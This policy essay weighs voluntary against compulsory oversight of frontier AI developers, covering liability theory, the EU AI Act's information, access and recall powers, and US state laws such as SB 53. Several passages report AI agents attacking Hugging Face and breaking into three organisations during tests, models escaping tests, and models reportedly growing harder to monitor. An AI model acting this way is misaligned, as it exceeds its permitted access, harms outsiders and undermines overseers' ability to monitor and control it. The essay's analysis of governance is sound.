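| Who | What they oppose | What they accept |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, September 2026 | New legal guardrails | Existing criminal and regulatory law; voluntary audits |
| Thierer and Chilson | Government approval before release; unexplained government orders | Voluntary testing; a federal law on frontier safety with clear standards |
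| Dean Ball | Licences for individual models; government agencies as auditors | Federal transparency law; private auditors certified by the government |

Thierer's testimony shows that a defender of permissionless innovation can still support federal oversight. He wanted Congress to override state rules on frontier models, and he objected to state-mandated audits for algorithmic bias. But he said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and its parent agency should oversee the safety of frontier models, and that Congress could give them more authority and money.

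Ball, a former White House staffer who contributed to Trump's AI Action Plan, set out his position in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* in June 2026, shortly before he was due to join OpenAI. He would turn state transparency laws into a federal law requiring every leading developer to publish a safety framework, and private bodies would check whether developers followed their frameworks. He leaves open whether certification should be compulsory or only bring advantages, such as protection from some lawsuits. If a company could not operate without a certificate, the certificate would be a licence for the company, even if no one licensed its models.

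### What regulators don't know

Ball wrote that when the government was restricting models in June, nobody inside or outside the administration knew what a company had to do to win approval. Officials had dismissed the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within days of hiring him, and the center's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis. Ball expected that even a standard published the next day might be irrelevant by September. He also argued that developers learn which safeguards work by watching how large numbers of people use a model, which they can't do while a regulator is holding it back.

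Chilson and Thierer emphasise the harm that regulators' mistakes can do. In *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, published in Out of Control, they responded to a suggestion by Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, that the government might release advanced models only once they were "proven safe". The FDA approved propranolol, a beta blocker, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and took until 1978 to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. They cite estimates that delays to beta blockers caused thousands of deaths each year. They argue that officials tend to be too cautious because the public blames them for a harmful drug but not for deaths among patients waiting for a good one.

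The beta-blocker example leaves out the people whom the FDA protected from bad drugs. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group that favours stronger regulation of technology companies, credits the agency with turning a trade of "snake oil salesmen" into a market whose drugs people travel to America to get. Chilson and Thierer also contrast the 10 to 15 years it takes to bring a drug to registration with the 10 to 15 months an AI model may stay current. The drug figure includes discovery and development, so it greatly overstates the wait for approval.

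Officials' ignorance is a good reason not to make them decide whether a model is safe, but a much weaker reason to excuse a developer from telling them what it knows, since they would learn from it. Supporters of agreements point out that developers and evaluators also lack reliable tests. If nobody can measure a model's dangers well, the developer's assurance that it is safe deserves less trust too.

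Waiting until a threat is concrete also depends on lawmakers being able to act quickly once it is. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* points out that ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but California did not pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, until September 2025.

### Rules that protect large firms

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape regulation to their advantage, for instance by obtaining rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. In his testimony, Thierer quotes Jennifer Pahlka, a former government technology official, as saying that "paperwork favors the powerful." Chilson and Thierer add that a large company can hire lawyers and survive a delayed launch, while a startup, a university laboratory or an open-source developer often cannot.

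David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Before his September remarks, Vance had already suggested in Paris in February 2025 that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts.

They may be right about the motive, but a company's motive doesn't determine what a rule would do. Companies that oppose regulation also have money at stake. Lawmakers can also write rules that spare small firms. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that frontier statutes cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. This would spare most startups from direct regulation, though a startup that builds its product on a large developer's model would still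 suffer if regulation delayed that model.

Capture is a more troubling objection to audits. A law requiring audits would guarantee auditors a market, and if companies chose and paid their auditors, lenient auditors would win more business. The field is also small, with an estimated few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, and METR has disclosed that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with AI company staff. Accenture, whose evaluators work inside Anthropic, has a separate business promoting Anthropic's tools to companies. Under Ball's proposal, auditors would begin by checking developers against safety frameworks the developers wrote themselves. He calls this a legitimate criticism but replies that nobody else yet knows how to write better frameworks.

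All of these conflicts, and the short deadlines, arose without a law requiring audits. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and got four, although the standard it follows says at least 20 are often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the law should require evaluations and specify how extensive they must be, to change the balance of power. A public body could also assign auditors and collect their fees, so a developer could not replace a strict one. The danger of capture is therefore a good objection to a badly designed audit law, but it gives little support to the present voluntary system.

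### Liability and the judgment-proof problem

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, describe Thierer's alternative as having the government enforce existing law and help industry regulate itself. They also acknowledge that developers have strong incentives to avoid catastrophic failures, which would damage their reputations and invite a regulatory backlash. Thierer testified that states could still use general laws to punish harmful uses of AI after the fact.

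Competition works best when the customer suffers the harm. Users will abandon a programming assistant that deletes their files. They have less reason to leave a company whose model serves them well but helps a criminal attack somebody else. In that case the victim has to rely on liability, the legal duty to pay for harm.

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls a party judgment-proof if it cannot fully pay the damages it owes. His example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that considers building a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage. The company might build the plant and spend too little on its safety because it cannot lose more than $100 million.

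In Shavell's model, *x* is the cost of taking care and *p(x)* is the probability of an accident, which falls as care increases. If an accident would do harm *L*, society should choose the level of care that minimises *x + p(x)L*. A company with assets *y*, smaller than *L*, instead minimises *x + p(x)y* if it is neutral about risk and has to pay for any accident it causes. It therefore spends too little on safety.

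Suppose an AI developer worth $10 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. A safeguard costing $300 million a year would halve that chance.

| | Developer | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | $10 billion at most | $100 billion |
| Expected annual loss without the safeguard | $100 million at most | $1 billion |
| Expected annual loss with the safeguard | $50 million at most | $500 million |
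| Annual saving from the safeguard | $50 million at most | $500 million |

Society gains $500 million from a safeguard that costs $300 million, so the developer ought to install it. But the developer would not do so on financial grounds, because it would save at most $50 million. Even a safeguard that eliminated the danger entirely would be worth no more than $100 million a year to the developer.

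The legal rule makes some difference. The table assumes strict liability, under which a company pays however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a company that took proper care pays nothing, which Shavell shows gives it a stronger incentive to take care. The developer would refuse an $80 million safeguard under strict liability, because it would save only $50 million in expected liability. It would accept the safeguard under a negligence rule, because proper care would remove the whole $100 million. It would refuse a $300 million safeguard under either rule. Negligence also requires a court to decide what proper care was. Anyone who doubts that a regulator can judge AI safety should have some doubts about a court too, although the court would know what went wrong.

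The leading developers are worth far more than $10 billion, so the problem affects them only when the harm is larger. It is worse for a smaller company with a comparably dangerous model. Exempting small firms, the obvious remedy for regulatory capture, would exempt the companies with the least to lose.

### Insurance and regulatory error

Defenders of liability can reply that the law could require insurance. If the developer had to insure against the full $100 billion, a fair premium would be $1 billion a year without the safeguard and $500 million with it. That $500 million saving would justify spending $300 million on the safeguard. Voluntary insurance would not work as well, because nine-tenths of the cover would go towards damages that the company could never have paid itself.

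Compulsory insurance has this effect only if insurers can see how careful the developer is. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that when insurers can't see this, compulsory insurance tends to weaken the incentive to reduce risk. An insurer that couldn't tell whether a safeguard was working would charge the same premium either way, so the developer would save nothing by paying for the safeguard. To set the right premium, the insurer would need access to the developer's systems and records, much as an auditor does. The law would also make insurance a condition of doing business, before the developer had caused any harm. Defenders of non-intervention who adopt this solution have therefore accepted a form of compulsory oversight, carried out by insurers instead of regulators.

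Lawmakers could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of capital. Shavell objects that this would exclude firms that could pay for the harm they were likely to cause on average but not for the worst case. Critics who worry about startups should dislike that. Shavell also considers criminal penalties, since the threat of prison may deter a manager more than the threat of bankruptcy deters the company.

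The better reply is that regulators can make mistakes. Shavell himself says that the value of safety regulation depends on the authority's ability to design it. In the example, the accident has an expected cost of $1 billion a year, so a rule that cost $2 billion a year would do more harm than it could prevent. The judgment-proof problem therefore shows that liability can fail, but not that a particular regulation would do better. The case for the safeguard also depends heavily on the assumed 1% annual chance of disaster. If the chance were one in 10,000, society's expected loss would be $10 million a year, and the safeguard would not be worth buying.

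### Property, secrets and speech

Some objections would apply even to a competent regulator, such as Google's concern about trade secrets under the EU's Code of Practice. A trade secret is property that loses its value once a rival learns it, so an order to publish a training method would destroy something the company had paid to create.

Chilson and Thierer object that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, gives AI systems some protection because they produce and convey information. Requiring approval before release would look like a prior restraint, a ban on speech before anyone has heard it. American courts will decide how far that protection extends.

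These arguments apply to some forms of oversight much more than others. A confidential accident report to a regulator, for example, doesn't publish a trade secret or stop a model from producing speech. Defenders of liability also need compelled disclosure, because a victim who sues for negligence has to show what the company knew and did, and usually has to get the company's records through the court. If the law never required the company to keep those records, the lawsuit may fail for lack of evidence.

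### The race with China

Trump wrote in the same September post, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Thierer had warned Congress a year earlier that conflicting state rules would amount to "shooting ourselves in the foot" in an "AI Cold War", and he blamed regulation for the weakness of Europe's digital economy. Ball writes that delay might hurt because developers earn back much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months after its release, so each week of waiting is expensive. Companies are also building data centres because they expect customers around the world.

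Ball's point is convincing about long or unpredictable delays, such as the one the administration imposed in June. It applies much less to a duty to publish a safety framework or report an accident, which need not delay a release. Thierer's complaint about conflicting state laws supports a single federal rule, which he favors, rather than no rule. Europe's technology industry has other disadvantages, including smaller capital markets, so its weakness is poor evidence of what regulation alone does. Whether oversight drives developers abroad is a separate factual question.

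The argument also assumes that a lead is valuable however a country obtained it. Sam Altman, whose company would benefit from a lighter burden, disagreed in September: "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." Sacks made a related charge, that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI" (DMVs are the offices that issue American driving licences). Fortune (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

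### Is intervention unwise or wrong?

Most of these are arguments that intervention is unwise, meaning that it would do more harm than good. That claim depends on evidence. Better-trained regulators or a serious accident that an audit could have prevented would weaken it. Another failure like the FDA's delay in approving beta blockers would strengthen it.

Thierer also makes a moral claim when he says that permissionless innovation "is just about freedom". If people have a right to build things without asking permission, then forcing them to ask is wrong even when the official is competent and the delay is short. Evidence about the harms and benefits of regulation can neither establish nor refute that claim.

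Thierer makes an exception to the right for concrete, near-term threats and accepts federal oversight of frontier safety. So he disagrees with supporters of regulation partly about how likely a danger must be before the state may act. The appeal to freedom is most persuasive when developers and willing customers bear the risks themselves, and less so when a model could injure people who have never used it, because they too have an interest in being left alone.

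## The case for legal compulsion, and the European Union's powers

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an OpenAI test in July 2026, and Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during other tests. None of the four organisations had agreed to take part or to bear the risks. When oversight is voluntary, the developer alone decides whether outsiders examine such dangers beforehand. Compulsory oversight removes that choice, because it is required by law and can be enforced against a developer that refuses.

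A restaurant cannot turn away a hygiene inspector, because its customers bear the risk of illness and cannot see into the kitchen. The possible victims of an AI-assisted attack are in a worse position than diners, who can at least eat elsewhere. But nearly every business exposes strangers to some risk, and governments don't inspect them all. The argument for compulsory inspection is strong only if the danger is serious and an outside examination could reduce it.

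### Why voluntary oversight may miss the worst cases

Voluntary oversight tends to reach careless developers last, if at all. A developer that has cut corners can expect a bad report from an outside evaluator, so it has more to gain by declining than one that has tested its model carefully, which can expect a good report and loses little by letting the evaluator in.

The public can't reliably tell from a refusal whether a developer has a poor record. A careful developer may decline oversight to protect its trade secrets, and a careless one can give the same excuse. If a poor record were the only reason to decline, customers could assume the worst of any developer that did, so every developer with a decent record would volunteer and only the worst would stay out. Even if the public guessed correctly that something was wrong, it would not know what the problem was.

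It is hard to know how often careless developers escape in this way, because nobody has examined the ones that decline. OpenAI and Anthropic admit more evaluators than most developers do and have also disclosed some of the worst incidents, but this may only be because their incidents are more likely to come to light.

A duty on every developer would also remove the disadvantage of cooperating alone. Suppose two rivals are about to release models. A month of outside testing would cost each of them €20 million but bring it €50 million in benefits by preventing accidents and reassuring customers. If only one tests, the other reaches the market first and also takes €100 million of its sales. The table shows what one developer gains or loses.

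| | Rival tests | Rival does not test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | Gains €30 million | Loses €70 million |
| Developer does not test | Gains €100 million | No change |

Skipping the test is more profitable for each developer, whatever its rival does, so both skip it and gain nothing. If a law made both test, each would gain €30 million. This result depends on the invented figures. If being the only one to test cost a developer just €20 million in sales, testing would be more profitable whatever the rival did, and no law would be necessary.

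Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology, warns in cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* that competitive pressure could lead companies to release products they have not tested enough. She is in charge of enforcing the AI Act and has an interest in the law being seen as important, but Anthropic and OpenAI made similar complaints about competition in September.

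A law solves this problem only if it covers the rivals too. According to the European Commission, the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to every company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. But they don't stop a rival from gaining an advantage outside the EU.

### A year of duties without enforcement

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The year in between shows how developers behaved when they had a legal duty but faced no fine for ignoring it.

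One duty was to publish a summary of the data used to train each model. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. It assessed five summaries from other developers. Four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus, and Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. If small teams could produce an adequate summary, the largest companies can't credibly say the task is too difficult. According to EUbusiness, the Act treats models already on the market in August 2025 separately, but all three companies had released newer ones by March 2026.

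The Commission also had trouble getting access to models. In May 2026 OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. By then the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, without reaching a similar arrangement, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say whether the Commission had formally asked for access. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported him as saying that the Commission would ensure it got access "if needed" once its powers began in August.

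Neither company was refusing all contact, since both told the Commission about their summer incidents before making them public, according to officials cited in Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The unpublished summaries are better evidence for compulsion than the talks about Mythos, because the law already required leading developers to publish them.

### Talks and requests for information

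The Commission's AI Office still prefers to start by talking with developers. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, calls technical dialogues with developers "a first tool of choice" and reserves the Office's formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Before using one of those powers, the Office may also open what the Act calls a structured dialogue. The Act sets no fine for declining to talk, but a developer that declines can expect a formal request next.

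*Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, allows the Commission to request the documents that the law requires a developer to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can also ask the Commission to send a request. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. The developer "shall supply" the information. Its lawyers may answer for it, but the company remains responsible if the answer is wrong, incomplete or misleading.

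The Commission can fine a developer for ignoring the request, even if its model complies with every other rule. It is harder to punish a developer that replies but leaves something out, because the Commission must first discover the omission, and most of the evidence is inside the company.

### Access to the model

If the information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can also evaluate the most advanced models to investigate systemic risk, the Act's term for dangers on a very large scale. The Commission's examples, quoted by Fortune (2026), include chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control. Under Article 90, the scientific panel can prompt such an investigation by sending the AI Office a formal warning called a qualified alert.

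Article 92 allows the Commission to request access through an application programming interface (API), the connection through which other software uses a model, or by other technical means, including source code. An API alone might provide only black-box access. The detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, also allow the Commission to demand the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. The Commission may demand every level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

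On paper, this is close to the "employee-like access" that Altman promised outside evaluators in September, except that OpenAI would have to grant it. But neither Article 92 nor the regulation mentions private interviews with staff. According to Mondaq, which publishes legal commentary, the AI Office can interview people and inspect premises when it investigates certain AI systems, including those that a developer builds on its own model. ChatGPT appears to fit that description. But this power applies to investigations of the system, and Articles 91 to 93 contain no equivalent for the underlying model.

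The regulation also covers developers that agree to an evaluation and then obstruct it. They must not impose technical or other limits that would materially impede an appropriate evaluation, and the Commission can set minimum connection speeds. If a test needed a million queries and the developer allowed only 1,000 a day, the evaluators would need almost three years. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs of what the evaluators do, because the developer could use them to learn which dangers the evaluators suspected and train the model to pass their tests.

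A developer that still refuses can be fined. Articles 91 to 93 do not authorise officials to enter its offices and take the weights, so even a compulsory evaluation depends on the developer giving access to the system.

### Outside experts and the developer's rights

The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list created by an earlier call, or directly from the scientific panel. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with that or any other developer during at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert with reasons, but it cannot choose or veto one.

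The rule on contracts may be awkward to apply, because METR and Apollo Research, which have some of the most relevant experience, gained much of it through agreements with the companies they would evaluate. The Implementing Regulation requires the Commission to take such agreements into account but does not forbid it to appoint an evaluator that has one. If the Commission read the rule strictly and excluded those evaluators, very few qualified people would be left.

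Experts must keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission must assess their security arrangements before appointing them. These rules partly answer the objection about trade secrets, since the developer discloses its secrets to people legally bound to keep them. They do less to address the risk of theft. When reporters asked in May how the Commission would protect access to a powerful model, Regnier gave no details.

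Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. The developer receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with other companies' secrets removed. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts hired by the developer can normally read the rest of the file without redactions, provided they keep the contents confidential. The Commission can withhold a document even from these advisers in exceptional circumstances, and neither they nor the developer can see its internal papers.

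If the Commission wants to disclose something that a company regards as a secret, it has to give the company a week to object. It may still disclose the information, but only after a reasoned decision and at least another week's notice.

### Restriction, withdrawal and recall

Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a developer to comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can instead accept the developer's own commitments to reduce the risk and make them legally binding.

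The Commission can order a developer to reduce a model's risk only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A developer that blocks the evaluation could therefore also delay the order. This condition does not apply to restricting or withdrawing a model, so the Commission may find that more drastic step legally simpler, provided that it is necessary and appropriate.

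Under the Implementing Regulation, the Commission can also order interim measures before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence points that way before a full investigation.

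A developer that disobeys can be fined, but how well a withdrawal works depends on whether people use the model through the developer's servers or download it. OpenAI could switch off European access to a model on its own servers. A company that has let people download a model's weights can stop offering them but cannot retrieve the copies. Compulsion after release is therefore much weaker against open-weight models, including those of DeepSeek and Alibaba.

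### How large the fines can be

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules on general-purpose models, ignores a request for information, refuses access or disobeys an order. The fine can be up to 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is larger.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Highest possible fine | Fine as a share of turnover |
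|---|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion | 3% |

For companies with annual turnover below €500 million, the ceiling is the fixed €15 million, which is more than 3% of their turnover. The actual fine may be much lower, because it has to be proportionate to the nature, gravity and duration of the offence. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but Article 101 contains no such exception, and Mondaq also gives 3% or €15 million for ignoring a request.

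A company with a turnover of €40 billion might pay €1.2 billion to avoid revealing something that would cost it more, and the Commission would still not have the information. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which normally accumulate until a company complies, but it does not set out a separate power to impose them. A large developer probably has more to fear from losing the European market than from the fine, while the reverse is probably true for a small developer.

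### What a company outside the Code has to show

Declining to sign the Code of Practice is not an offence under Article 101, but it changes how a company shows that it meets the Act's duties.

Besides the documentation, copyright policy and training data summary, every provider must give information to businesses that build on its model, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack, as Nemko Digital explains.

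A signatory can show that it follows the Code's measures. A company outside the Code has to explain its own method for each duty and produce evidence that the method works. Meta, for example, could submit its safety procedures and test results, and the AI Office could ask why they were sufficient.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters another way. If he means that non-signatories must match each of the Code's measures, the voluntary Code would be compulsory in practice, and Meta's complaint of over-reach would look much stronger. The Act itself requires non-signatories to meet only the duties it sets out.

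Staying outside the code also has practical disadvantages. Under the Commission's guidelines, non-signatories should expect to receive more requests and provide more detail, according to Christoph. When the Commission sets a fine, it must consider commitments made under a code, and a non-signatory has made none.

### The requests of August 2026

The Commission used its new powers within a month. It sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, whose firm works with the recipients. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. That report fits Mätzler's date and rules out the 29 August date given by Mondaq.

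Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety and security, including the use of outside evaluators and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Supporters of compulsion predict that some companies will stay out of a voluntary process, as these had. The description also suggests that a company could avoid the second set of requests by talking to the AI Office, even if it had published no summary.

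The documents were titled "Simple request for information", but a company had to answer any request based on Article 91. That article has no category of simple requests and requires the provider to supply the information, and Article 101 provides for fines. Mondaq explains that companies may ignore a "simple" request about certain AI systems, though they can be fined if they reply with incorrect or misleading information. That rule does not cover general-purpose models.

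Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the largest companies had replied to the safety questions. Their answers are only modest evidence that compulsion works, because OpenAI and Anthropic were already talking to the Commission. The responses of the 30 or so companies that had avoided the talks would be a better test.

### Questions about the summer's incidents

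On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their models escaped from tests. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates these questions to October, citing unnamed people, but Virkkunen gave the November date on the record three days later.

The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires. But Virkkunen said the Commission still lacked an overall picture, had learned of some cases from the press, and believed that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. A legal duty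 to report cannot produce information that a company never collected, but it can give the company a reason to start collecting it, especially if negligence is enough for a fine.

The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, a step that could add to trade tensions with the United States. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers. By early December it had announced no evaluation under Article 92, no order under Article 93 and no fine.

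The Act may not clearly cover these cases, because the models were being tested when they attacked. Its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. KultureGeek points to Article 55, which requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks that arise from development. The Commission's case would be easier to make if the models were already on sale in Europe than if they existed only inside the company.

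### Staff, scope and the courts

The AI Office employed more than 140 people in the spring of 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. It added 38 more at the end of July. Pour Demain, a nonprofit that campaigns for strong enforcement, has recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Even if all 38 recruits had joined the safety unit, the unit would have had about half that number.

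Expertise may be harder to find than staff. Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to test the most advanced models. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in September the Commission was still building its own secure facilities for such tests. Until they are ready, the Commission has to rely heavily on what developers report about themselves. Pour Demain and other groups asked the EU, in an open letter that Uuk summarises, to build the capacity to verify such claims, including those about computing power and test results. Insiders may provide some of the missing information, since the AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for complaints from businesses that build on a model.

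The Act also leaves some models outside the Commission's reach. It excludes military uses, as Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, acknowledged in Agence Europe. A developer could also keep a model out of Europe, or use it only within the company. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Its interim power to keep a model off the market suggests that it can act before release, but a developer could argue that the exclusion of research models prevents this, and no court has yet decided how the two provisions fit together. The gap matters because a company may use its most capable model internally for months before selling it.

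Finally, a developer can challenge the Commission's decision before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine under the Act. A challenge doesn't suspend the decision unless the Court orders it. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and most of its investigative steps restart that period, up to a total of ten years. The period also stops running while a case is before the Court.

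These safeguards protect developers from a regulator's mistakes, one of the main worries of those who oppose regulation, but they also slow enforcement. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives some idea of the pace. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers in August 2023, and later against TikTok, Meta and others, but none of those early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph believes that platforms took the law more seriously once the Commission began asking questions. An AI developer may replace its leading model more than once before a comparable case ends.

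## Compelling a developer in the United States

No American agency has the kind of powers over frontier models that the European Commission has. An official who wants information from an unwilling developer has to use general laws, such as consumer protection law, or one of the few state laws written for frontier AI. Most of these laws let officials compel a company to hand over documents or answer questions. Very few would let an outsider test a model, and changing a company's conduct usually takes a court order or a settlement.

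| Body | What it can demand | How it can change a developer's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional committee | Documents and testimony | Only by persuading Congress to pass a law |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Reports, documents and testimony | Orders and settlements, which may include outside audits |
| Commerce Department | Answers to industry surveys | Export controls |
| State attorney general | Documents and testimony | Lawsuits and settlements |
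| California's Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports and summaries of some risk assessments | No power of its own; the attorney general can seek penalties |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is missing from the table because it works by agreement.

The Commerce Department's power to question developers comes from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial supplies. In 2023 President Biden used the act to order companies training the largest models to report their safety test results. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the statute remains, and a president could issue a similar order without Congress. Export controls are quicker but less precise. In June 2026 they led Anthropic to disable two models for every customer, but officials do not learn anything about a model by restriction alone.

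### State laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53 was the first American law on frontier developers, according to *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025), a client alert from the law firm Jenner & Block. A year earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models test them and hire an outside auditor every year. SB 53 relies on disclosure instead. New York later amended its RAISE Act to resemble SB 53.

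| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers, with similar thresholds |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Much the same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
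| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Outside audit | Not compulsory | Not compulsory |

SB 53 requires large developers to describe their approach to outside assessment and disclose how much outsiders were involved in assessing each new model. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that no outsiders were involved.

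The penalties are small for these companies. A $1 million fine would take 0.0025% of the revenue of a developer with $40 billion in revenue, whereas the EU can fine up to 3%. A company might commit several violations, but it would take more than a thousand maximum fines to reach the EU's limit.

SB 53 also defines reportable incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Since the attack on Hugging Face caused no reported injuries, OpenAI could argue that SB 53 did not require it to report the attack.

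Illinois' SB 315 goes further than either law. It is the only one of these state measures that requires large frontier developers to undergo an outside audit, even if they don't want one. How much the auditor learns will still depend on what access the company must give and who chooses the auditor.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 would make a credible audit easier to obtain, but neither would compel a developer to have one. State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, as introduced, would have the attorney general license private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary and would give a developer a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on their conduct.

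### Federal attempts to override the states

Developers object to following different rules in each state, and the federal government has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Bonta, California's attorney general, opposed the ban, arguing that a fast-changing technology needs the flexibility states can provide (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*). The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it. An effort to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill failed later that year.

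Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override a state law by statute, and a court can strike it down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

States have continued to legislate in the meantime. In the autumn of 2026 Newsom signed two more bills on AI safeguards and an order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). By October Bonta's office had opposed three federal attempts to block state regulation (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and was still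 preparing to defend the state's laws.

A federal duty on developers would also need a statute. The bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner put forward in September 2026 would bind developers only if both chambers passed it and the president signed it, or Congress overrode his veto. Trump rejected new guardrails that month, so he looks unlikely to sign it.

### Subpoenas

A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, on a subject Congress could legislate on. If a company refuses, the House or Senate can hold it in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute. A committee can sometimes ask a court to order compliance instead. Both routes can take months or years, and the Justice Department may be reluctant to prosecute if the president sides with the company.

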